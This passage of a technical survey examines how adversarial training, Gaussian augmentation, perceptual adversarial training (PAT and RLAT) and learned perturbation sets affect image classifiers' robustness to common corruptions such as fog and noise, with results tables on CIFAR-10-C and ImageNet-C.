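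Adversarial training can change that, depending on the norm. Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature, and the model needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. Splitting the weight evenly doesn't change the prediction on ordinary data, but it lowers the penalty from ε to 0.71ε under an ℓ2 attack and to 0.5ε under an ℓ1 attack, because the attacker has to divide a limited budget. The penalty stays at ε under an ℓ∞ attack, which can change every feature by the full amount at once.

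Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this by solving for the best weights in an example with two core features and three spurious ones. With ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers, the model relied more on the spurious features as the attack radius grew. With an ℓ∞ attacker, it relied on them only when they had a larger scale than the core features, which made them harder for the attacker to overwhelm. The researchers then disturbed the correlation between the core and spurious features, which hurt models that could use all the features more than models limited to the core ones.

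The calculation uses the expected loss, which assumes unlimited data, so this conflict comes from the data distribution and the attacker's norm together, not from limited data. The result applies only to linear models whose core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. That condition holds reasonably well when the spurious feature is the background, but not when it is the object's color.

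The researchers then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard ones. The 20 covered two network designs (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two norms (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and five radii per norm. One test was ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects against varied backgrounds, in unusual positions and from unusual viewpoints. Relative to their ImageNet accuracy, the adversarially trained networks did worse on ObjectNet than the standard ones. On ImageNet-C, the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy was roughly the same for all the networks. Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference between the two tests by noting that noise and blur damage the object and the background alike, which leaves the correlation between them intact.

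Three problems weaken that comparison as evidence. ObjectNet changes position and viewpoint as well as background, so its results alone cannot show that backgrounds caused the loss. The ImageNet-C figures cover noise, blur and digital corruptions but omit the weather group, which contains fog. A constant average ratio is also compatible with gains on some corruptions and losses on others.

Tests that change only the background are more convincing:

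- **ImageNet-9** pastes objects onto backgrounds taken either from the same class or from a random class. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds was larger than for the standard networks in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. For a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 radius of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its starting value, compared with 9.7% for the standard network.
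- **Waterbirds** places land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The gap between the two was larger than for the standard network in all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks.

The stronger effect of ℓ2 training agrees with the theory. But on a third network design, the gap was sometimes smaller after ℓ∞ training than after standard training. The theory can explain why ℓ∞ training would leave a model's reliance on a spurious feature unchanged, but not why it would reduce that reliance.

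A spurious feature can protect a model from adversarial attacks as long as the correlation holds. The researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their class and trained networks on them in the standard way. Networks trained with more reliable tints were more accurate under attack on test images with the same tints. Adversarial accuracy measured on data that resembles the training set can therefore partly reflect cues that would fail on other data.

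These results offer little support for the claim that adversarial training hurts robustness to corruptions. They predict losses when objects no longer appear against their usual backgrounds, and most ImageNet-C corruptions don't change that pairing.

### How much loss the data require

When adversarial training hurts corruption accuracy, much of the harm comes from lower clean accuracy, so it matters whether that loss is avoidable. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) studies two classes of Gaussian data with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. It compares the best possible standard classifier with the best possible classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, so limited data and imperfect training don't affect the comparison.

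For uncorrelated features and equally common classes, the two classifiers coincide only when the means of all useful features have the same size and that size is at least ε. The attack then weakens all of these features equally, so there is no reason to prefer one over another. Real data would almost never meet that condition, so some loss of clean accuracy is normal. But the loss grows only with the square of ε, so it should be small when the radius is small.

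The constant in front of ε² can still be large when there are many weak features. For example, suppose there are independent features with standard deviation 1, one with a mean of 2 and 1,600 with a mean of 0.05. An attacker with ε = 0.05 can cancel all the weak features, so the best robust classifier ignores them. Its clean error is 2.3%, ten times the best standard classifier's 0.23%, although accuracy falls by only two percentage points.

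Real networks often lose more accuracy than that. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in image benchmarks are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If so, the eight-point loss in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment reflects limited data or the training method more than an unavoidable tradeoff. The theorem of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues covers only Gaussian data and clean accuracy, so it cannot settle the question for photographs or corruptions.

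### Protecting against every shift of a given size

Common corruptions change the whole distribution of test images, so a natural idea is to protect against every such change up to some size. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, analyze an attacker who does this. The attacker may move some inputs further than others, as long as the root-mean-square distance stays within ε. (This distance between distributions is called the 2-Wasserstein distance.) For linear regression with squared error, the worst-case loss is:

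$$\left(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\theta^\top x)^2\right]} + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2\right)^2$$

The penalty is again ε times the length of the weight vector, but it is now added to the root-mean-square residual rather than to each residual separately. Mehrabi and colleagues show that this attacker also creates a tradeoff between standard and worst-case loss in regression. In their Gaussian classification problem, the tradeoff disappears when the attacker's distance is ℓ2, so whether it exists depends on the task and the norm.

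A model trained this way has a guarantee against fog only if ε is at least as large as the change that fog makes, and such a large ε can ruin the model. In the two-feature example above, the fog-like disturbance has a root-mean-square size of 1. Once ε reaches 1.005, the weights that minimize the worst-case loss are all zero, and the model ignores its input. A model trained on that one disturbance has a mean squared error of 0.17 under it, compared with 0.31 for the standard model and 0.72 for the adversarially trained one.

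## How the radius and the norm decide the outcome

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can raise or lower corruption accuracy depending on the radius. Kireev and colleagues (2021) measured a corruption accuracy of 74.5% with standard training, 82.7% with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual radius of 8/255. The gain is much smaller on larger images, and accuracy on fog and contrast falls even at very small radii.

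### The search over radii

The researchers trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, many times from scratch, changing only the radius. The ℓ∞ radii ran from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and the ℓ2 radii from 0.01 to 1. Besides adding the adversarial perturbations, they altered the training images only with random crops and mirroring, because stronger augmentations might have resembled the test corruptions.

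The best ℓ2 radius was 0.1, a fifth of the usual radius. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each color value by less than half of one of its 256 levels. Corruption accuracy reached 83.4%, and clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.6%. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the corruptions. Its last row is calculated from the published accuracies.

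| ℓ2 radius | 0 (standard) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
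| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| *All 15 corruptions* | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| *The 12 other than noise* | 80.1 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.5 | 72.7 |

Much of the gain comes from the three noise corruptions. Without them, the improvement at a radius of 0.1 shrinks from 8.8 points to 3.7. At the usual radius of 0.5, a gain of 4.8 points becomes a loss of 1.6.

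A larger network gave similar results. Its corruption accuracy was 75.6% with standard training, 84.8% with the best ℓ∞ radius and 85.5% with the best ℓ2 radius. The loss at 8/255 does not appear in every study. The network that Mądry's group trained at that radius beat a standard network by 3.7 points in Yin and colleagues' comparison. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also reports an improvement to 79.2% for a public ResNet-50 trained at 8/255. Kireev and colleagues trained every network for a fixed number of epochs and kept the last version, which may have disadvantaged the large radii.

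They also chose the radii by accuracy on the 15 test corruptions, which makes the results slightly too favorable. To check this, they repeated the search with the benchmark's four extra corruptions. On CIFAR-10, the best radius stayed the same for each norm. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the best ℓ∞ radius changed, but the test accuracy did not. The bias is probably small because they tuned only one number. But the extra corruptions include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which closely resemble some of the test corruptions, so the check does not show that the same radius would suit a different mix. For fog or contrast alone, for example, the best radius in the table is zero.

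### Why the best radius for attacks is too large

A network has to be trained on perturbations of length about 0.5 to resist attacks of that length, because adversarial robustness does not extend far beyond the training radius. Almost all the corruptions are larger than both 0.1 and 0.5, so adversarial training can only help against them indirectly, by making the network smoother.

That benefit levels off as the radius grows, while the losses keep increasing. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rises by 36 points between radii of 0 and 0.1 but by less than two points after that. Accuracy on brightness, which tends to follow clean accuracy, falls by about one point up to a radius of 0.1 and by another seven up to 0.5. The best radius is the point where the losses begin to outweigh the gains, which is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise.

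For a very small radius, a first-order approximation shows what adversarial training does:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\; L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2$$

The second term penalizes a steep loss around the image. Kireev and colleagues tested whether penalizing the gradient directly would work equally well. At the best penalty strength, corruption accuracy rose to between 78% and 79%, less than half the gain from ℓ2 adversarial training. Even at a radius of 0.1, the search for the worst perturbation must therefore have an effect that the gradient penalty lacks.

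Another way to limit the harm is to train on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Kireev and colleagues tried mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% adversarial images, but none clearly beat training only on adversarial images at a well-chosen radius. AdvProp, which processes clean and adversarial images with separate normalization layers, scored 82.9%, almost the same as plain ℓ∞ training.

### Larger images and the choice of norm

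On 100 classes of ImageNet, ℓ2 training raised corruption accuracy by 0.9 points, to 48.4%, and ℓ∞ training raised it by 0.2. The ℓ2-trained network was slightly worse than the standard one at the two mildest severities and 2.5 points better at the highest. Kireev and colleagues do not report repeated runs on this dataset, so chance could account for part of such a small gain.

The best ℓ2 radius there was no larger than 0.1, although each image has 150,528 values instead of 3,072. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each value by less than a tenth of a pixel level. This probably explains why clean accuracy and corruption accuracy both hardly changed.

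Public ImageNet networks use much larger radii. *Revisiting Batch Normalization* tested two ResNet-50s, one trained with an ℓ2 radius of 3 and the other with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Their accuracies on ImageNet-C were 31.1% and 23.8%, lower than those of standard networks. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages from the training images, was partly responsible. Recalculating those averages on corrupted images raised accuracy to 46.9% and 38.1%. The networks had therefore kept more useful information than their original accuracies reflected, but the recalculation requires a batch of corrupted images.

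Kireev and colleagues found ℓ2 training slightly better than ℓ∞ training on both their datasets. On CIFAR-10 the radius matters more than the norm. An ℓ∞ perturbation at 1/255 has an ℓ2 length of up to 0.22, and ℓ2 training at a similar radius of 0.2 gives almost the same corruption accuracy (82.9%, against 82.7% for ℓ∞ training). ℓ2 training has a larger advantage only at smaller radii, and its best result is 0.7 points above the ℓ∞ result.

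*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) compared the norms on ImageNet by pairing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii that gave similar clean accuracy. It tested public networks on a separate set of altered photographs, sorted into 16 broad classes. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy in percent, on the ordinary ImageNet task in the first row and on this set in the other rows.

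| Test images | Standard | ℓ2, radius 3 | ℓ∞, radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.8 | 62.8 | 63.9 |
| Low-pass filter (blurred) | 39.0 | 40.3 | 38.5 |
| High-pass filter (fine detail only) | 33.7 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Uniform noise | 38.0 | 26.1 | 26.3 |
| Reduced contrast | 83.6 | 32.1 | 29.3 |

The ℓ2-trained network does better on blurred images, and the ℓ∞-trained network does better on images that contain only fine detail. Gavrikov and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider network. But the choice of norm makes little difference for contrast and noise, because the accuracy both networks lose is far larger than the difference between them.

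### Calibration on corrupted images

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80% to its answer. Kireev and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

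$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. On CIFAR-10-C, the ECE was 16.6% for the standard network, 10.8% for the best ℓ∞ network and 10.5% for the best ℓ2 network. Calibration on clean images became slightly worse, with the ECE rising from 2.9% to 3.9% for ℓ∞ and 3.7% for ℓ2.

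Some of the improvement on corrupted images could come from less extreme predictions, so the researchers also applied temperature rescaling, which divides a network's outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This changes the confidence but not the predicted label. With the constant chosen on clean images, the ECE on corrupted images was 11.3% for the standard network and 5.8% for the ℓ2 network, so the ℓ2 network kept its advantage.

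A lower ECE does not always mean a better classifier. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE kept falling as the radius grew, even after accuracy had started to drop. A network that gives all ten classes the same probability would be perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than random guessing.

The benefit to calibration is doubtful on the larger images. On ImageNet-100-C (corrupted images from 100 classes), ℓ∞ adversarial training raised the expected calibration error from 10.0% to 12.4%, while ℓ2 training lowered it to 9.4%. After temperature rescaling, the standard and ℓ2 networks had nearly equal errors of 6.4% and 6.5%.

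### Why Gaussian augmentation can overfit to one noise level

Kireev and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to every training image gave worse results on CIFAR-10-C than adversarial training. They attributed this to the geometry of noise in many dimensions. For an image of d numbers, the length of the noise is about σ√d, with a standard deviation of only about σ/√2. For σ = 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 image, the length is 2.77, give or take 0.04. Almost every noisy copy therefore lies close to a sphere around the clean image. Training on these copies lowers the average loss on that sphere, but the objective does not require a low loss inside it. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss in a ball that includes the clean image at its center.

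The researchers confirmed this by adding noise of different strengths to 1,000 test images. The network trained at σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss just below that level and higher loss on both cleaner and noisier images. They call this σ-overfitting. The ℓ2-trained network did not show it.

*Training Image Derivatives* (2023) reports the same problem with σ = 0.055. As the networks grew larger, their training error on noisy images slowly fell, but their test error rose on clean images and at other noise levels.

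Leaving half of each batch clean mostly fixes the problem, because the network is then also trained on the clean images at the center of the sphere. On CIFAR-10 this raised corruption accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0% and clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. Each version used its best σ, which was 0.05 without clean images and 0.1 with them. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

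| Training | All 15 corruptions (%) | Three noise corruptions (%) | Other 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 52.9 | 80.1 |
| Gaussian, all images noisy | 80.5 | 84.6 | 79.4 |
| Gaussian, half clean | 85.0 | 89.8 | 83.9 |
| ℓ2 adversarial, radius 0.1 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.8 |

When half the training images are left clean, Gaussian augmentation matches adversarial training on corruptions other than noise. It does better on noise, where it has the advantage of having trained on one of the test corruptions. Adversarial training therefore beats only the poorly designed version of Gaussian augmentation. Its practical advantage is that it requires no knowledge of the corruptions except to choose the radius.

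The effect is stronger on ImageNet-100. Training with noise on every image lowered corruption accuracy slightly, to 46.7%, even at the smallest σ in the search, 0.001. Leaving half the images clean raised corruption accuracy to 55.2%, above the 48.4% from ℓ2 adversarial training, although clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.8%. This only partly fixed the problem, since the loss at σ = 0.2 was still about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45.

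Rusak and colleagues found that training with a single well-chosen noise level, σ of about 0.5 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, worked better than sampling from several levels, which reduced robustness to corruptions other than noise. They started from a network that already handled clean images and kept half of each batch clean, so their training was less likely to overfit to one noise level.

### Random noise in other norms

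Gaussian noise resembles random noise of a fixed ℓ2 length. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, tried the same idea with other measures of size:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

A low p tends to produce noise with a few large changes, and a high p tends to produce many changes of similar size. For p = 0, the researchers set a chosen share of the numbers to 0 or 1. They drew this noise at random rather than searching for the worst case. The table gives error rates in percent for one network design on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The corruptions are the usual 15 and the four extra ones.

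| Training noise | Clean error | Error on 19 corruptions | Error on the 15 other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| ℓ∞, size 0.02 | 25.1 | 48.6 | 45.5 |
| ℓ∞, size 0.04 | 28.9 | 47.7 | 47.0 |
| ℓ2, size 1 | 24.8 | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| ℓ2, size 2.5 | 29.0 | 46.3 | 46.4 |
| p = 0.5, larger of two sizes | 26.4 | 43.1 | 44.2 |
| Mixture of p = 0, 2 and ∞ | 26.0 | 39.3 | 41.8 |

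Training on stronger ℓ2 or ℓ∞ noise lowers the error on the noise corruptions but raises it on clean images and the other corruptions. ℓp noise works better with low values of p than with high ones. Training on noise with p = 0.5 or 1 even protected networks against random ℓ∞ noise better than training on ℓ∞ noise did.

The mixture gives the best results, but it combines ten noise sizes for each norm, while each single-norm network trained with one size limit. Noise drawn from anywhere inside a ball varies little in size, because in 3,072 dimensions almost all the volume is near the surface. The mixture's advantage could therefore come from its range of sizes as much as from its range of norms, and the experiments do not separate the two.

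On Tiny ImageNet, the best mixture of norms lowered the average corruption error by 2.8 points, while no single norm lowered it by more than 0.8. Adding mixtures to existing augmentation methods helped mostly with noise on the CIFAR datasets, but sometimes helped with other corruptions on Tiny ImageNet.

Random noise also helped less on Tiny ImageNet in more recent experiments. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, added noise to patches of the training images and left out the noise types in the test set. Adding this noise to random erasing, which blanks out parts of an image, raised corruption accuracy from 72.9% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C but only from 26.4% to 27.5% on TinyImageNet-C. Their best network combined noise and erasing with generated images, artistic styles and other augmentations, and reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C.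 That is about ten points above Kireev and colleagues' best ℓ2-trained ResNet-18, although the networks also differ in design and length of training.

Training on random corruptions can also fail to help with other corruptions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial" to mean ordinary Gaussian noise and blur, not perturbations found by a worst-case search. Brief fine-tuning on one of these corruptions improved accuracy on images with that corruption but did not affect accuracy on images with the other.

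### Combining norms at the usual radii

Much work on adversarial training still uses the radii designed for attacks. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train separate copies of a network on clean images, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks, and regularly average their weights. They report that a ResNet-18's accuracy at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C was 75.2% with ordinary ℓ∞ training, 76.4% when they combined the two kinds of attack, 77.7% with ℓ∞ attacks and clean images combined, and 77.8% with all three.

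The copy trained on clean images therefore contributed more than the second norm. This fits Kireev and colleagues' finding that the usual radii reduce clean accuracy too much. Wang and colleagues did not include a standard network or one trained with a smaller radius in this comparison, so it is unclear whether averaging weights works better than reducing the radius.

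## Training on realistic or perceptual changes instead of pixel norms

Tuning the radius does not prevent the losses on fog and contrast, so some researchers have changed the perturbation set. One approach limits how different the altered image looks instead of how much its pixel values change. On CIFAR-10 this gives slightly higher corruption accuracy than the best pixel norm, but the losses on fog and contrast remain. Another approach trains a generator to add a realistic corruption, such as snow, and trains the classifier on the generator's output. This can greatly improve accuracy on the corruption the generator imitates, even when that corruption is fog, but there is little evidence that it helps with unrelated ones.

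### Why pixel norms describe corruptions badly

A pixel norm measures how much the color values change but not how those changes are arranged across the image, so it poorly predicts how much harm a corruption does. Brightening an image changes nearly every value but keeps the object's outline, while blur can remove the outline with much smaller changes.

If a pixel-norm ball is large enough to cover severe fog, then around a low-contrast photograph it can include a blank gray image. No classifier could label that image correctly, so training could not make the worst-case loss small.

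Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compared several measures of distance between images with human judgments. Participants saw an original image and an altered one for a second each and said whether the two were the same. The altered images came from seven kinds of attack, including ones that shift pixels sideways or change colors. Pixel norms gave very different distances to attacks that people noticed about equally often. Another measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed the change.

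### Measuring distance with a network's activations

Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS in 2018. It passes both images through an image classifier and compares the activations, which are the numbers that each layer outputs. At every position in a layer, LPIPS first scales the list of activations to length 1. Laidlaw and colleagues also divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate. If φ_l(x) stands for the scaled activations of layer l, the distance is:

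$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\lVert\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\rVert_2^2$$

Zhang's group chose the weights α_l to fit human judgments of similarity. Laidlaw's group gave every layer the same weight, which works nearly as well.

LPIPS describes some common corruptions better than the ℓ2 distance does. At the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, LPIPS is 0.13 for brightness, 0.33 for fog and 0.39 for contrast, whereas the ℓ2 distance is largest for brightness and smallest for contrast. Kireev and colleagues also checked whether each distance rises with a standard network's error as severity increases. LPIPS matched the error better than ℓ2 did on blur, weather and digital corruptions, but not on noise.

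### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the usual objective and replaces the pixel norm with LPIPS:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\right]$$

The network that defines the distance can be a fixed one, such as AlexNet, or the classifier that is being trained.

The inner maximization is much harder than with a pixel norm. PGD needs a direction that raises the loss as fast as possible for a given distance, which for ℓ2 is simply the gradient. For LPIPS, the direction also depends on the Jacobian J, the matrix that shows how each activation responds to each pixel value. To first order, the best step of size η is:

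$$\delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla_x L}{\lVert (J^{+})^\top\nabla_x L\rVert_2}$$

J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. For an image with 150,528 color values, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the step with an iterative method.

PGD must then move the image back if it has left the allowed set. In ℓ2, this only requires shortening the perturbation. But the images within a given LPIPS distance form an irregular shape, and no formula gives the nearest point in it. PGD can approximate that point by searching along the straight line back to the original image, but each trial point requires another pass through the network.

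For training, Laidlaw's group uses a cheaper attack called Fast-LPA, which subtracts a penalty from the loss when the image goes too far:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L(\theta,\tilde x,y)-\lambda\max\left(0,\;d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\right)$$

Fast-LPA raises the penalty weight λ on a fixed schedule and never moves the image back within the limit, so some training images exceed it. With the ten steps used in training, the attack still needs 21 forward passes and 11 backward passes.

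PAT was designed to resist unfamiliar attacks, and it does so better than training on pixel norms. On 100 ImageNet classes, 32.5% of test images withstood all five kinds of attack left out of training, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 training. The results on common corruptions are less convincing. Laidlaw's group reports only relative mCE, which on CIFAR-10-C was about 0.5 for PAT, 0.54 for ℓ2 training and 1.59 for standard training. That score favors networks with low clean accuracy, and the two PAT networks had clean accuracy of 82.4% and 71.6%, compared with 94.8% for the standard network. Even on this score, PAT was slightly worse than standard training on weather corruptions of the ImageNet classes.

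Kireev and colleagues found that the group's published ImageNet network was 45.2% accurate on corrupted images, compared with 47.5% for a smaller standard network. It was almost four points more accurate than the standard network at the highest severity, but 15 points less accurate on clean images. As with pixel norms, a radius chosen for attacks was probably too large for corruptions.

### Perturbing the activations directly

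To avoid the difficult search over images, Kireev and colleagues developed relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). Suppose first that the distance uses a single layer of the classifier itself. The classifier can then be written as h(φ(x)), where φ computes the activations up to that layer and h does the rest. With L now taking the classifier's output and the correct label, the attack is:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(h(\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

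Writing u for the change in the activations gives an equivalent problem:

$$\max_{\delta,\,u}\;L\big(h(\phi(x)+u),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert u\rVert_2\le\varepsilon,\;\; u=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)$$

The last condition requires some image x + δ to produce the new activations. RLAT drops that condition, which leaves:

$$\max_{u}\;L\big(h(\phi(x)+u),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert u\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

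This is an ordinary ℓ2 attack on a layer's activations, so shortening u is enough to bring it back into the allowed set. Dropping the condition that some image can produce the activations can only raise the maximum, so an exact solution would protect against every change within the LPIPS limit. It would also protect against activations that no image can produce, which may waste some of the network's capacity.

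The full method perturbs the input, the output of the first convolution and the outputs of the four main groups of layers. Each has its own limit:

$$\lVert u_l\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_l,\qquad \varepsilon_l=\frac{1}{l}\,\frac{d_l}{d_{\text{in}}}\,\varepsilon$$

Here d_l is the number of values in layer l and d_in is the number in the image. Kireev's group chose this rule because it worked better than the simple alternatives they tried. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the layers, and RLAT takes a single step of length ε_l along each. The step is approximate, so RLAT offers no guarantee. Still, its CIFAR-10 network resisted LPIPS attacks better than the ℓ2 and PAT networks tuned for corruptions.

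The table gives accuracy in percent. "Consistency" is an extra loss that penalizes AugMix networks for giving different predictions on differently altered copies of the same image.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| PAT with Fast-LPA | 93.4 | 80.6 | 71.5 | 45.2 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
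| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 52.3 |
| AugMix and RLAT | 94.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 54.8 |
| AugMix with consistency | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with consistency and RLAT | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

RLAT trains much faster than PAT. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours with RLAT and 9.4 hours with PAT on the same kind of GPU, compared with 1.3 hours for ℓ2 training and 0.8 hours for standard training. RLAT also scored higher, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the paper reports an overall accuracy of 80.6% for PAT, while PAT's accuracies at the five severities average 82.4%. Both figures are below the result for plain ℓ2 training.

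RLAT's gain over ℓ2 training is small: 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.4 on ImageNet-100-C. Three runs of RLAT on CIFAR-10 varied by only about 0.2 points, so the CIFAR-10-C gain is probably not due to chance. But it comes almost entirely from noise and glass blur, and it shrinks to less than 0.2 points without the three noise corruptions. RLAT was slightly worse than ℓ2 training on fog (76.7% against 77.5%) and contrast (62.6% against 63.5%), and both methods remained well below standard training on these two corruptions. Severe fog and contrast changes are far from the clean image in both LPIPS and ℓ2, so a small perceptual ball does not contain them either.

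RLAT is more useful when combined with augmentation. It added 1.9 points to AugMix on CIFAR-10-C and 2.5 on ImageNet-100-C. It also raised the CIFAR-10-C accuracy of DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through another network, from 85.3% to 87.8%. Most of the benefit does not depend on the perceptual distance, since adding ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training to AugMix gave 88.3% on CIFAR-10-C, 0.2 points less than adding RLAT. On ImageNet-100-C, RLAT added only 0.6 points to training on stylized images and to training with a learned noise generator.

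### Learning a perturbation set from examples

A small perceptual ball leaves out fog because it allows only slight changes. Another way to define the set is to let the image change a lot, but only as a real corruption would change it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use a generator g that takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z and returns a corrupted image. The perturbation set is then:

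$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\lVert z\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The attacker searches over the vector z, which might control the type and strength of the corruption. PGD is easy again, because moving z back into the allowed set only requires shortening it.

The generator learns from pairs of clean and corrupted images. An encoder network sees both images x and x̃ and summarizes the difference as a distribution q over z, and the generator tries to rebuild the corrupted image from z and the clean one. A third network predicts a distribution p over z from the clean image alone, so that the generator can later corrupt new images. Training maximizes:

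$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid \tilde x,x)}\left[\log p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tilde x,x)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the two distributions over z close. Wong and Kolter prove that if training does well enough on both terms, the learned set contains a close approximation to the real corrupted image.

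They trained the generator on 12 non-noise CIFAR-10-C corruptions at the highest severity, then tested classifiers on those 12 and on three held-out corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). The last column of the table shows accuracy when an attacker chooses z within a radius of 10.2, which covers about three-quarters of the real corruptions. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | 12 training corruptions | Three new corruptions | Attacked through the generator |
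|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 20.6 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 16.8 |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Worst case from the generator | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

Training with the generator avoided the usual loss of clean accuracy and beat training on the corrupted images themselves. The generator can produce mixtures of corruptions and intermediate strengths that the fixed images lack. But the worst-case search made almost no difference unless an attacker was choosing the corruption. For ordinary corruptions, random samples worked just as well and took much less computation to produce.

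In a second experiment, training on real images worked better than adversarial training through the generator. The task was to label the material at each point in photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 kinds of lighting. Accuracy was 45.2% after training on the real photographs, 41.7% after adversarial training through the generator, and 37.2% after training with one kind of lighting. Adversarial training was better only against the worst lighting the generator could produce, by 35.4% to 27.1%.

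### Model-based robust training

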